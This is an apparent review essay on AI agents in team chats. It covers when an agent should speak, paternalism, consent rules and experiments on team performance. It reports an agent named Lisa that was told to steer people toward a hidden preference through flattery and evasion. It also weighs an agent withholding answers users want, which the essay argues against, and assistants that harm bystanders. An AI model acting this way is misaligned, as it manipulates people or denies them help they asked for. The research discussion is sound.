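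Some bystanders lost control because the assistant did nothing to help them. In one grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant learned to leave it there because freeing it would never help the user. An agent in a group chat could do something similar by answering only the most senior engineer's questions.

One remedy is to have the agent maximize the total of everyone's empowerment. In the test-copy example, the total falls from 3 bits to 2, so the agent would leave the bookings alone. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 grids where an empowering assistant had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these grids and didn't change significantly in the others, but the user reached fewer goals. The total can also rise when one person loses options. If A went from two possible tests to eight and B from four to two, the total would rise by 1 bit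 even though B had lost half their options.

People might learn to work around the assistant, but the simulated bystanders never did, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in offices. The results do show that an agent can help the person it serves while unintentionally harming someone else in the same place. When an agent helps a group, someone therefore has to decide how much weight to give each member's ability to act.

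### Older arguments for holding back

Development aid has the same difficulty on a larger scale. In the World Bank paper *Helping people help themselves*, Ellerman (2001) proposed that aid agencies take a more Socratic approach, in which clients take responsibility for their decisions. The underlying puzzle is how an outsider can help people become independent of outside help. In *A Fundamental Conundrum in Human Affairs*, Ellerman (2025) argues that such help has to be indirect, and that the helper should create the conditions in which people can actively help themselves.

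In *Helping People Help Themselves*, Ellerman (2004) argues that helpers must not override or undercut people's capacity to help themselves. According to a review on the website GEO, helpers override this capacity by imposing goals or strategies on people, and undercut it with generosity that keeps them in need of more. The review applies both prohibitions to teachers, managers and doctors as well as aid agencies.

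The engineers' agent could break either rule. If it named the cause of every fault for a year, the engineers might lose the ability to find causes themselves, and the agent would have undercut them. If all five wanted the payments working and the agent stayed silent because it had decided the newcomer should learn, it would be imposing its own goal on them. Ellerman's argument is therefore a reason for an agent to hold back, but also a reason not to do so against people's wishes.

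Subsidiarity is the principle that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do. Pope Pius XI gave a well-known statement of it in his 1931 encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno*, where he called such takeovers an injustice. He also objected to taking from individuals what they can do by their own effort and giving it to the community. He thought the state would be more effective if it left lesser matters to smaller groups and concentrated on what only it could do.

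The European Union's founding treaty has a more practical version. In areas where the Union shares power with its member states, it may act only if the states can't sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better. Under this test, the engineers' agent could take over only if the engineers couldn't do the job well enough on their own, even if the agent would be faster. What counts as well enough depends on how much harm a delay would do.

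The comparison is loose, because an agent in a chat isn't a larger body with authority over the engineers. But the principle also applies inside the group. If the newcomer can follow up the question about last night's settings, the other four engineers have a reason to leave it to the newcomer, and the agent has a reason to leave it to all five.

### Giving work back to preserve skill

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind propose how AI agents and people should assign tasks to one another. They suggest that a system should "perhaps occasionally" give people tasks it would otherwise have given to an AI, so that people keep their skills. These tasks would need doing anyway, although the title of The Decoder's article, *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*, makes them sound invented.

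The reasoning comes from an older observation about automation. When machines do the routine work, people step in only for unusual cases and serious failures. Those are the hardest cases, and people face them without the experience that routine work used to give them. They remain responsible for the outcome but may no longer be able to judge whether the machine did the job properly.

New staff face a further problem because, in many jobs, people become experts by doing the narrow, repetitive tasks that employers are most likely to give to AI first. The proposed system would track what junior staff can do and give them work slightly beyond it. The AI would supply templates and do part of the task with them, then withdraw this support as they improved.

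This conflicts with the programming assistant that Ellis and colleagues built, which writes the predictable parts of the code so that people can concentrate on the important choices. A beginner may need to practise writing those predictable parts. Similarly, searching a log for the first failure may be a useful exercise for the newcomer on the engineers' team, but it is a chore for the engineer on call.

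The DeepMind researchers did not test the proposal. They do not say how many tasks a person would need to do to keep up a skill, or who should bear the loss when the person is slower than the AI or makes a mistake it would have avoided.

### The charge of paternalism

Suppose a shop's customers can't pay at three in the morning, and the engineer on call asks whether anyone knows what is wrong. The agent knows but says nothing, because a newcomer to the group is learning. If the shop is losing $200 a minute, fifteen minutes of silence costs it $3,000, which nobody in the chat agreed to spend on teaching the newcomer.

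Withholding the answer would be paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. The engineers are adults who know their jobs, and they asked a question about their own system. A human colleague who knew the answer and kept quiet would be expected to explain why.

The agent's theory may also be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues set out to design AI help that would teach people, but found no type of help that reliably did so. The delay would certainly cost the engineers the money, and the newcomer might learn nothing from it.

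People also have good reasons to give up options and skills. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that chooses to have a child. The family will have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but an agent that discouraged them to protect their options would be working against what they wanted. Likewise, someone who runs a small shop may not want to understand databases, and may want the answer so that they can spend their time on something else.

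Withholding help can be most harmful to people with the fewest alternatives. An on-call engineer can phone a colleague, but someone alone with a legal deadline or a worrying symptom may have nobody else to ask. An agent that answers that person with a question to encourage independent thinking could do serious harm.

Not volunteering an answer is different from refusing to give one. The engineers lose no option they already had if the agent lets them work, and interrupting people who want to think also disregards their wishes. But these are weak reasons to stay quiet when the agent knows something the engineers would obviously want to know, because they can't choose between getting the answer and practising on the problem themselves if they don't know an answer is available.

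### Consent, requests and urgent harm

The engineers could agree in advance on a rule for the agent that holds until they change it. For example, the agent might wait fifteen minutes before naming a cause. If it stays silent during that time, it is doing what they asked, not imposing its own idea of what is good for them. A developer's rule about discouraging reliance lacks this justification because the engineers had no say in it.

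*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* recommends settings that would make such rules more precise. People could let the AI carry out a task but require their approval for certain steps, or let it lead at one stage and not at another. The engineers might want the agent to collect logs from the start but not share its diagnosis.

Consent is less straightforward when people change their minds. Suppose someone types "just tell us" after five minutes. If the agent answers, the rule was only a default. If it refuses because of what they agreed on Monday, it is overriding what they want now, and the objection applies again. *Intelligent AI Delegation* says that users should be able to withdraw consent at any time, though it allows for agreed terms or penalties. The engineers also have to decide who can withdraw it. If any one of them can, the least patient colleague can end the newcomer's practice.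 If all five must agree, one person can keep the answer from the other four. The newcomer may also have agreed to the rule only because the team lead proposed it.

An agent that gives help on request avoids the worst form of paternalism, because it never refuses. This works only if people know there is something to ask for. The agent could post one line saying that it has a possible cause and will share it if anyone asks. That line is itself a small hint, and some of the engineers may stop searching and wait. Asking in front of colleagues can also feel like giving up, particularly for someone three weeks into the job. A private reply would avoid that, but one engineer would then have information that the rest of the team lacked.

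An exception for urgent harm is necessary whatever the engineers have agreed. Engineers who accept a slower repair in order to practise can't accept it on behalf of customers who are trying to pay. The exception should be specific enough for the agent to apply. "Speak at once if a real customer's payment fails" is much easier to follow than "speak if the situation is serious". Even a specific rule can fail to cover harm that builds up slowly, such as a fault that charges a few customers twice each week.

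The exception should let the agent speak but not act, because an emergency doesn't make its diagnosis any more likely to be correct. If the agent can't tell whether customers are affected, it should usually speak, because staying silent by mistake could lose the shop a morning's sales, while an unnecessary answer would deprive the newcomer of one chance to practise.

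## Experiments with agents in group discussions

A rule such as waiting fifteen minutes determines when the engineers' agent may speak, but we need experiments to learn how people react when it does. In most experiments so far, an agent joined people who were brainstorming or discussing an open question, so the results are more useful for understanding interruptions and influence than for understanding how to find a fault with one cause.

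### Prompting quiet members

Before agents could contribute useful ideas, researchers mostly had them manage the discussion. In *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, Do, Kong and colleagues (2022) built an agent that followed a small group's chat and encouraged members who were contributing little. Sending the quiet person a private message was the most effective method and the one people liked best.

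An agent that prompts quiet members of a group can mistakenly prompt someone who is already contributing or miss someone who isn't. Do and colleagues studied both mistakes in *To Err Is AI* (2023). People were more willing to accept an agent that missed quiet members than one that sent mistaken prompts, and they had a better experience of the discussion with it, but they also participated less. An agent that learned only from how much people liked it would probably prompt too rarely. Giving people a chance to dispute a mistaken prompt improved their experience.

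### Two experiments at IBM

In *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations*, Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) tested Koala, an agent that contributed ideas in Slack, the chat software their coworkers at IBM already used. Eighteen employees took part in groups of three whose members had worked together before. A group had three minutes to brainstorm on a question such as what to give away at a customer conference, and then picked its three best ideas.

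Every group did this three times, first without Koala, then with a version that replied only when addressed, and finally with a version that could also join in unprompted. When someone posted a message, the final version drafted a reply, rated its value to the conversation from 0 to 100, and posted it if the rating was high enough. Koala's ratings were unreliable, so the researchers added fixed rules, such as staying quiet when a message named another member of the group.

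Koala produced 73% of the ideas in the rounds it took part in, and a third of the ideas that groups chose as their best. No participant preferred to work without it. Participants liked that it got them started and summarised what they had said. About a third of them noticed mistakes, including summaries with themes that nobody had raised.

But 13 of the 18 preferred the version that waited for someone to address it. The unprompted version wrote so much, so quickly, that people were reading when they wanted to be writing. One participant compared it to "a pedantic student who wouldn't create space for others to participate". Even when Koala waited, one group began by asking it the whole question and then mostly chose among its answers, which one member felt had left less room for original ideas.

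These preferences may partly reflect the experiment's design. People always used the unprompted version last, after two other rounds, and a long message is a bigger nuisance in a three-minute session than in an hour-long one.

Some participants tried to manage Koala by talking to it. One wrote, "koala - leave the rest to us, ok?" and later added that the group would call on it if necessary. Koala had no setting that made it stay quiet until called on. Another participant said they would have chosen the version that spoke unprompted if they could have switched it off for a while.

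Nine months later, 14 of the 18 came back to try a new version with a better language model, instructions not to dominate the conversation, and a settings panel that any member could use at any time. The panel controlled whether Koala could speak unprompted, how highly it had to rate a reply before posting it, whether it replied in the main conversation or a side thread, and whether it shortened long messages.

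Participants found the new Koala quieter and better timed, and no group set it to reply only when asked. On average, they rated the usefulness of its controls 4.46 out of 5. So their earlier preference for an agent that waits may have been mostly a reaction to bad interruptions. The evidence for this is thin, because participants were comparing the new version with one they had last used nine months earlier, and the researchers had changed the model, instructions and settings together. Some participants still found Koala irritating, and one disliked how often it praised their ideas.

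Some of the settings didn't work as people expected. Three groups moved Koala's replies into side threads to reduce the distraction, but then had to keep checking the threads. One person assumed that a "high" threshold would make Koala speak more, but it made Koala speak less.

From the two experiments, Houde and colleagues drew up a list of what people might want to control:

| Question | Possible settings |
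|---|---|
| When does the agent contribute? | After every message, when someone names it, or after a long pause; only if a reply is valuable enough; only after asking permission; only once people have started or have finished typing |
| What does it contribute? | Conventional or unusual ideas; the length, tone and format of messages |
| Where does it contribute? | In the main conversation or in a side thread |
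| How do people instruct it? | Through a settings panel, by giving it a role or a persona, or by telling it in the chat |
| Who can change its behaviour? | Any member, an administrator, or a majority of the group |
| How do developers put this into effect? | Through instructions to the language model or through fixed rules outside it |

The experiments offer little evidence on who should control the agent's settings. Only one group had a member who took the initiative to change them, and that person later worried about having imposed on a colleague, who didn't mind. One participant suggested letting only a few people adjust the settings, as with an office thermostat, and another wanted the group to vote on each change. A third pointed out that in a large group, many people don't read every message and would miss the vote.

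### Why people are reluctant to dismiss an agent

People may not dismiss an agent even when they have a way to. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, had 18 pairs of friends, colleagues or partners hold video calls with Lisa, a speaking agent with a cartoon face. The pairs played consultants advising a school and discussed three questions for 12 to 15 minutes each, including how to divide the limited space in a new school on Mars. One member of each pair had instructions to argue for a strong preference and the other for a flexible one. Lisa also had a preference, hidden from the participants, and tried to steer them towards it.

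Each pair used three modes:

- In Roundtable mode, Lisa sat at a virtual table with the pair. It could raise a hand, with an audible ping, or speak after three seconds of silence. The pair had no button to control it.
- In Peripheral mode, Lisa started at the edge of the screen and could only raise its hand. Either person could press a button to bring it to the table or send it away again.
- In Breakout mode, Lisa was absent from the shared call. Each person could talk to it in a private room, where it couldn't hear the main discussion.

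People made the agent, Lisa, wait until they had finished a thought, but they seldom ignored its raised hand altogether. One said they were following "normal coworker norms". Pairs also turned to Lisa when the conversation lapsed or to check a decision they already agreed on, which gave it another chance to argue for its own preference. They knew that Lisa didn't need such politeness, but they were polite partly because of the other person on the call. One participant explained, "You're afraid of the judgment of other humans".

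In Peripheral mode, most people invited Lisa in earlier than they had meant to because they were curious about its raised hand. The hand was a weak sign that Lisa had something to add, since the software raised it automatically after Lisa had been silent for two minutes. Once Lisa joined, most pairs kept it in the discussion until the end, even when visibly frustrated. One participant said that sending it away "didn't really feel worth it". Using the button could also start a separate discussion. When one participant removed Lisa, the other asked, "Why'd you kick her out?"

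Most conversations in Peripheral mode therefore ended up much like those at the roundtable. People still ranked Peripheral mode as their favourite more often than any other, so they may value having control even if they rarely use it.

A group chat has the same problem, because everyone can see who told the agent to be quiet. An engineer who wants more time might say nothing because a colleague seems to like the agent's help. Johnson and colleagues suggest that an agent could fade into the background by itself when people stop engaging with it, though they did not test this. If the group agreed on a time limit in advance, that would also mean no one had to dismiss the agent. People may find it easier to dismiss a text agent than one with a voice and a face, since someone at IBM was happy to tell Koala to leave the rest to them.

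### Influence that people don't notice

When both people could hear Lisa and one challenged a claim it made, the other often joined in. They also noticed when it took sides. Lisa tended to agree with whoever had the stronger preference, because that person's views dominated the conversation. That person often responded by softening their position or drawing attention to their partner's ideas. In the same way, an agent in the engineers' chat could easily reinforce the view of the four who suspect the network if it didn't already have evidence for the newcomer's theory.

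The private rooms in Breakout mode had some advantages. Pairs usually agreed on a plan before they consulted Lisa, divided the questions between them, and brought back only what they thought was relevant. But some people used the rooms to prepare arguments against each other. In one pair, each person asked Lisa to help defeat the other's argument. People also reported what Lisa said selectively, and sometimes claimed it agreed with them when it might not have.

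Participants were less critical of what Lisa told them in private, because Lisa usually began by agreeing with them. In the discussion about a course on global citizenship, Lisa's hidden aim was to teach students to see humanity as one interconnected system. One participant asked about cooking as a way to bring people together. Lisa praised the idea, didn't answer the question, and suggested that students trace where each ingredient came from. Another pair had agreed on cultural experiences such as a Japanese tea ceremony. They came back from their private rooms talking about trade routes, and trade shaped the rest of their conversation.

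These examples show how an agent can steer a group by influencing one member at a time, but not how often this happens. Participants' ratings of Lisa's influence on their final decisions did not differ significantly between modes. This could be because people overlooked its influence in private, or because private conversations had no extra effect. Lisa was also instructed to persuade, so an agent with no hidden aim might steer people less.

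Participants with strong preferences reported watching for errors more in Peripheral mode than in Breakout mode. They also reported leaving less of the effort to Lisa at the roundtable than in the other modes, but this result may not be statistically significant. The paper gives a p-value of 0.046 for the overall difference, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Because the modes changed Lisa's presence and people's control over it at the same time, the experiment can't separate their effects.

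Letting the new engineer ask for the answer privately therefore has a drawback, because the colleagues who could spot a mistake in the reply wouldn't see it. Posting the question and the reply in the chat afterwards would let colleagues do some of that checking, but the engineer would lose some privacy.

### Leaving the ideas to people

Brainstorming workshops run by Govers and colleagues suggest a narrower role for an agent. Teams turned to the final, on-request version of the tool mainly when they were running out of time or had run out of ideas, and fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from it. Some participants objected on principle to using it earlier. One worried that the AI's suggestions would displace ideas the team might have had, and another thought the tool was teaching people "not to think".

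The researchers recommend that an agent contribute ideas only when the group has run out of them (saturation), keeps returning to the same ones (fixation) or has been silent for a long time. Early on, it should offer hints rather than complete ideas. It can do more later in the session, when the group is sorting its ideas, and by the end it can propose solutions.

The workshops give stronger evidence that people want to go first than that an agent should step in at saturation, fixation or silence. The final tool didn't detect any of these, because people decided for themselves when to use it. People who ask for help know they are stuck, but an agent would have to guess. Five engineers who have gone quiet may be waiting for a test to finish. Fixation is even harder to judge, because the engineers' interest in the network looks like fixation only to someone who already thinks the network is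 not the cause.

Govers and colleagues also credit the change from unprompted to requested help with making people less anxious and giving them more control, but their measurements don't directly support this. The significant differences were between teams with the final tool and teams with no AI, and only when they discussed a companion chatbot, not software that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. The questions were also about how anxious and in control people would feel if they were responsible for the product, not about how they felt when the tool interrupted them. The complaints about the early version are better evidence against unprompted ideas, though that version's messages were also much longer.

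### Agents that look things up

People may mind being interrupted with facts less than with ideas. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called Scout that searched the web for information a group seemed to lack. The meetings were typed chats in which four or five baseball fans had four and a half minutes to predict the result of a game that evening. For some games they predicted the winner, and for others whether the total runs would be above or below the bookmakers' figure.

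The agent Scout used a language model to rate how urgently the group needed information. It could reply quickly to a direct question, but it held back less urgent facts until enough conversation had passed since its last message. In one chat, the group doubted that the San Francisco Giants' pitching was good enough to beat the Boston Red Sox. Scout reported that the Giants' pitcher had done well in recent games. The group still favoured Boston, but by less. It predicted a win by one or two runs, and Boston won by two.

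Half the groups had Scout for each question, and the groups swapped after each one. When groups predicted the winner, their average error was 25% lower with Scout. They picked the right team 76% of the time with it and 60% without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Scout made no significant difference to predictions of total runs, which were right 41% of the time with it and 45% without it.

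Schumann and colleagues suggest that the agent helps only people who already know enough to use its information. This is plausible, because the fans were poor at predicting runs even by themselves. But the trial doesn't establish it, because the difference in Scout's effect between the two kinds of prediction fell just short of statistical significance. Three of the four authors work for Unanimous AI, the company behind Scout and the chat platform.

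Scout was much less overbearing than the first Koala. It wrote 18% of the messages in its groups, slightly fewer than the average person, and the people in those groups wrote as much as they did without it. In surveys after the sessions, 82% of responses described its contributions as timely. The trial didn't include an agent that only answered questions, so it can't show whether people benefited from unrequested facts or just from having an agent to look things up.

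The engineers' agent is more like Scout than Koala because it also has a fact to offer. But people who learn a pitcher's recent form still have a judgement to make, whereas the engineers, once told the time of the settings change, would have little to do except confirm it.

### How developers teach timing

Koala and Scout both relied on a language model's ratings to decide when to speak. A developer can instead train a model on examples, but then someone has to decide when the agent should speak in each example.

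In *DiscussLLM*, Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025) gave that job to another language model. It took questions from the website Yahoo! Answers and invented a group of people who might discuss each one. It then chose a type of help, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept, and wrote a conversation in which someone's remark called for that help. An assistant named Nexus responded to the remark and didn't speak again. In one example, people claim that the American emergency number 911 has to do with the Titanic. Nexus corrects them, and one of them thanks it.

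The researchers produced about 88,000 examples this way. They trained a model to read the conversation after each turn and output either a special token for staying silent or the start of a reply. In an alternative system, a small, fast model decided whether to speak and a larger one wrote the reply.

The single model stayed silent on 96.6% of the turns where silence was correct, compared with 93.2% for the split system and 81.7% for a model without this training. This score leaves out the turns where the agent should have spoken, so a model that never spoke would score 100%. The researchers also measured how well the trained models predicted the wording of Nexus's replies, but that doesn't test whether they would have spoken at the right time. Every conversation contains one moment for the agent to speak, so the data includes no discussions where the agent should have stayed silent throughout.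 The people in the conversations are also fictional, so the experiments couldn't show whether real participants would find Nexus annoying.

CAPA (September 2026) is an agent that stands in for an absent participant, and its evaluation counts silence at a speaking opportunity as a failure. That is reasonable for a stand-in, because the absent person's views may otherwise go unheard. But the same silence could be right for an agent meant to let the people present work out a problem themselves. A timing score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the agent's role.

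Wang and colleagues instead asked the people in each conversation to mark an ideal turn for a message and a range of turns they would have accepted. The table shows how often each way of choosing a moment matched at least one participant's ideal turn, or fell within at least one participant's acceptable range. Model figures are averages across 28 configurations of the 15 models.

| Who chose the moment | Ideal turn | Acceptable range |
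|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Models, deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, able to see the next five turns | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Outsiders, deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Models, with the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |

The models could recognise a good moment to speak when they had the whole conversation, but they struggled to predict that a better moment would come. Models that decided live placed messages 27% of the way through a conversation on average, while participants preferred 49%. Seeing five more turns helped little, perhaps because the models spoke about 11 turns too early on average.

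The participants marked their preferences after the conversation, when they knew how it had turned out, so the outsiders are a fairer comparison for the live models. The models did slightly worse than the outsiders on average. However, the best configuration matched someone's ideal turn 32.8% of the time, more often than the average outsider did, so poor timing is not inevitable for AI agents.

The conversations were also fixed, so nobody could react to a message. If the engineers' agent gave a hint in the second minute, the rest of the discussion would change, and the original transcript could not show whether the hint had helped.

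### What the participants might have learned alone

These experiments provide evidence about when people welcome an agent, how comfortable they are with it and how it can sway them. They don't show whether a group would have gained more by solving the problem without the agent, partly because of how the researchers designed the comparisons.

In the first IBM experiment, the video calls and the baseball trial, the same people worked under every condition. This makes differences in preference or accuracy easier to detect, because each person is compared with themselves. But it hides lasting effects of any one condition. If predicting games without Scout taught the fans to pay more attention to pitchers, they would keep doing so on the next question, when they had Scout again. Both sets of predictions would improve, and the comparison would show no benefit from working without Scout.

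Govers and colleagues used separate teams, but each team met only once. Participants who used the tool to discuss the companion chatbot reported more confidence in their ability to assess the chatbot's risks than those without the tool. The researchers did not test whether tool users could then assess the next product better without help.

Another limitation is that none of these experiments included an agent that had the solution and withheld it while people searched, which is the position the engineers' agent is in. A brainstorm has no single answer to withhold, and in Scout's task, nobody could know in advance who would win that evening.

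People's own impressions can't supply the missing evidence. After the baseball sessions, 77% of responses favoured the forecasts made with Scout. The fans had some basis for that opinion because they had made forecasts both with and without it, but they had no comparable way to judge what they might have learned by predicting games without Scout for a whole season.

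## Experiments on how teams perform when AI joins them

People can enjoy working with an agent that makes their work worse, or dislike one that improves it, so researchers also need to measure what teams produce. Qin (2025) describes a long-standing hypothesis in AI research that an effective AI partner for a human team should behave like a person and be more intelligent than one. In experiments, however, capable AI systems have sometimes helped teams, sometimes made no clear difference and sometimes slowed them down, so the engineers' agent should not necessarily join in whenever it knows more than they do.

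### Two comparisons with different answers

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well they did together. If H, A and C are those three scores, there are two ways to judge the combination:

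- Gain over people alone = C − H
- Gain over the better of the two = C − max(H, A)

On average, the first gain was positive and the second was negative. The combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, which makes it possible to average results from different tasks.)

When an AI is more accurate than people, a team can do better than people working alone but worse than the AI alone. In one task, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time when they saw the AI's predictions. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting every prediction.

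The same researchers had people classify pictures of birds. People scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. No random mixture of the two sets of answers would be expected to score above 81%, so people must have had some sense of when to trust the AI. The hotel review result doesn't show this, because someone could also score 69% by following the AI on a random 78% of the reviews and their own judgement on the rest, without knowing when the AI was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

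The other experiments fit this pattern. When people were better than the AI, people and AI together beat either alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, people and AI together scored 0.54 below the AI alone, but 0.74 above people alone.

The type of task also mattered. The combination scored 0.27 below the better of the two when people chose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 above it when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The 0.19 comes from only 34 results and isn't significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two types of task is significant. Explanations and statements of confidence from the AI made no significant difference on average, so the engineers' agent may not improve results much by saying how sure it is.

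An agent deciding whether to speak should care mostly about the first comparison, because if it stays silent, the engineers will work without it. The second bears on whether they should hand the whole problem over to the agent. It also suggests that people who receive a correct diagnosis may not use it. But the baseline in the first comparison is a person working alone, so it doesn't show how much an AI adds to five people who are already working together. About 85% of the results came from tasks with fixed options, and all of them predate the agents developers now put into team chats.

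### A skilled partner that got in the way

Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, tested what happens when an AI replaces a team member. In a video game, teams of two had a minute to collect ingredients for a recipe. Two teams shared a screen and had to avoid bumping into each other. The 110 teams played 12 rounds, and after the sixth, the game's own automated player replaced one member of some teams.

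*When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024), a Harvard Business Review interview with Kogut, reports that the automated player, playing alone, collected an average of 7.5 ingredients per round, compared with 6.4 for people. Only 3% of people outperformed it. But in the first round after the change, teams with an automated player collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that kept their original members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last.

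Success in this game depends on staying out of other players' way. According to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance*, people with an automated partner became worse at anticipating other players' movements, bumped into them more often, and got less done themselves. In surveys, they reported less trust and motivation, and 84% preferred a human partner, although the whole team earned a bonus for doing well.

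The disruption also spread to all-human teams that shared a screen with a mixed team. Their results fell in the first round after the change, and they contributed as much to the combined loss as the mixed teams did.

Some of the loss could come from losing a familiar partner, since the comparison teams had kept theirs. The abstract of an earlier version of *Super Mario Meets AI* describes also introducing new human players at random, which would help separate this explanation from an effect of automation. Kogut told Harvard Business Review that only an automated replacement disrupted the neighbouring team. That supports an effect specific to automation, but it was brief enough that measuring only the first round would have overestimated the harm and measuring only the last would have missed it.

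Performance fell most in teams of low and medium skill, while teams of the most skilled players collected slightly more after an automated player joined. Columbia Business School suggests that skilled teams had routines that made it easier to integrate the new player.

The engineers' agent would join the team without replacing anyone. Its messages also can't physically block a colleague, so the experiment is more relevant to what the agent does than to what it says. For example, if the agent restarted the payment software while someone was running a test, it would ruin the test, however good its reasons.

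*Interlopers or Catalysts?* describes AI players with the opposite design. Developers of an online game made them less skilled than people and hard to tell apart from them. Human players became more engaged and teamed up with friends more often, perhaps because they credited their successes to their own ability. This result concerns engagement, not how well teams played, and few workplaces would want an agent that lets people win.

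### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

An AI that supplies ideas needs less physical coordination than one that moves around a shared screen. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Participants spent a day developing proposals, such as new products or packaging, for real needs in their business units. They worked alone or in pairs of one research specialist and one commercial specialist, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Experts rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

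The table shows the proposals' average quality, in standard deviations above the average for one person without AI, and the share that ranked in the top 10%.

| Who developed the proposal | Proposals | Quality | In the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

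One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. For an existing team, however, the important comparison is between pairs with and without AI. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.24). They were also more likely to reach the top 10%, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either. The researchers suggest that people who already had a partner gained less from the chatbot because it partly did what a human partner would have done.

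AI may also have made people worse at choosing between ideas. Everyone wrote five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. The chosen ideas were still better on average with AI, because the initial ideas were better. The researchers suggest that people chose less well because chatbots tend to agree with their users, and because people find it harder to judge ideas they haven't fully worked out themselves. The engineers would need this kind of judgement when choosing a permanent repair they must defend to the bank.

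There was some evidence that AI made the pairs more balanced. Pairs without AI tended to write proposals that were either mainly technical or mainly commercial, perhaps because the more influential partner prevailed. More of the proposals fell in between when pairs used AI.

The participants with AI had also received an hour's training in using it for this kind of work, so the results reflect both the chatbot and the training. Most participants were paired with a stranger. The chatbot responded only to their prompts, so the experiment can't show whether an agent's unrequested ideas would have helped them as much.

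### More ads per person, with less variety

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, researchers randomly paired 2,234 people with either an AI agent or another person and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could act without a prompt from its partner. Every ten seconds, the software had it decide whether to send a message, edit the text, change the image or wait.

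People with the agent each submitted about 50% more ads than people in human pairs, but a human pair still submitted more ads in total than one person with an agent. The rules favoured people with the agent. The agent couldn't submit ads, so its partner could decide alone, whereas both members of a human pair had to confirm each ad.

The experiment had no group of people who worked alone. Someone working alone could also have submitted ads without waiting for anyone's agreement, so the experiment can't show how much of the 50% came from the agent's help and how much from not having to coordinate with another person.

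On a seven-point quality scale, raters scored the text from people with the agent 0.32 points higher and their images 0.14 points lower. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared almost five million times. The two kinds of team didn't differ significantly in how often users clicked, how much each click cost or how long readers spent on the report.

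The researchers argue that this overall result hides a benefit from better text. They estimate that the agent's effect on text quality raised the click rate by about 1%. Users clicked on only 0.14% of the ads they saw, so that is roughly 14 extra clicks per million views.

Ads made with the agent were also more alike in wording, especially when people left more of the writing to it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that AI didn't narrow the gap in quality between people's best and worst ideas, but ideas can vary in quality and still resemble one another. The paper on the ad experiment suggests preserving variety by having people brainstorm without the agent first and then use it to carry out their ideas. Many participants in the workshops that Govers and colleagues ran wanted to work in that order.

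When people worked with the agent, more of their messages were about the task, while people in human pairs made more social remarks. Human pairs who socialised more also submitted more ads, so their chat may have helped them to coordinate. In pairs with the agent, more task-focused messages were associated with better text and images. The paper's abstract describes task-focused communication as having "produced" these improvements, but participants chose how to communicate, so people who were good at making ads may have had more to say about them.

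None of these teams had two people and an agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether people talk to one another less when an agent joins them. That matters to the engineers because an agent that handled talk about the task efficiently could still make the group worse if it replaced conversations the members need to work well together.

### Bots that helped without knowing the answer

In all of these experiments, the AI was supposed to be good at the task. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested simple bots that sometimes behaved at random. They put 4,000 people into 230 networks, each with 20 positions. Everyone had to choose one of three colours so that no two neighbours matched, and the group had five minutes. People could see only their neighbours' colours, and earned more the sooner the whole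 network finished.

Groups get stuck in this game even when everyone plays sensibly. Suppose Ana and Ben are neighbours, both are green, and each also has an orange neighbour and a purple one. Whichever colour either of them picks, they will match a neighbour, so neither has a reason to change. But if Ana's orange neighbour switches to purple, Ana can turn orange and resolve the conflict. The neighbour's switch may create a new conflict elsewhere, but the people there may be able to fix it.

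A player who always avoids conflicts would never switch colours if it made their own position worse. Shirado and Christakis therefore replaced three people in some networks with bots that picked a colour at random 0%, 10% or 30% of the time and otherwise minimised conflicts. They placed the bots in positions with many neighbours, positions with few neighbours or random positions.

Without bots, 20 of 30 groups solved the problem, and the median time was 232 seconds. When bots held the positions with the most neighbours and acted randomly 10% of the time, 17 of 20 groups solved it, and the median was 103 seconds. Bots that never acted randomly reduced the number of conflicts, but the conflicts that nobody could resolve lasted longer. Bots that acted randomly 30% of the time disturbed people throughout the network. The 10% bots also reduced stubborn conflicts between people who had no direct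 connection to a bot, because the bots' neighbours changed how they played with others.

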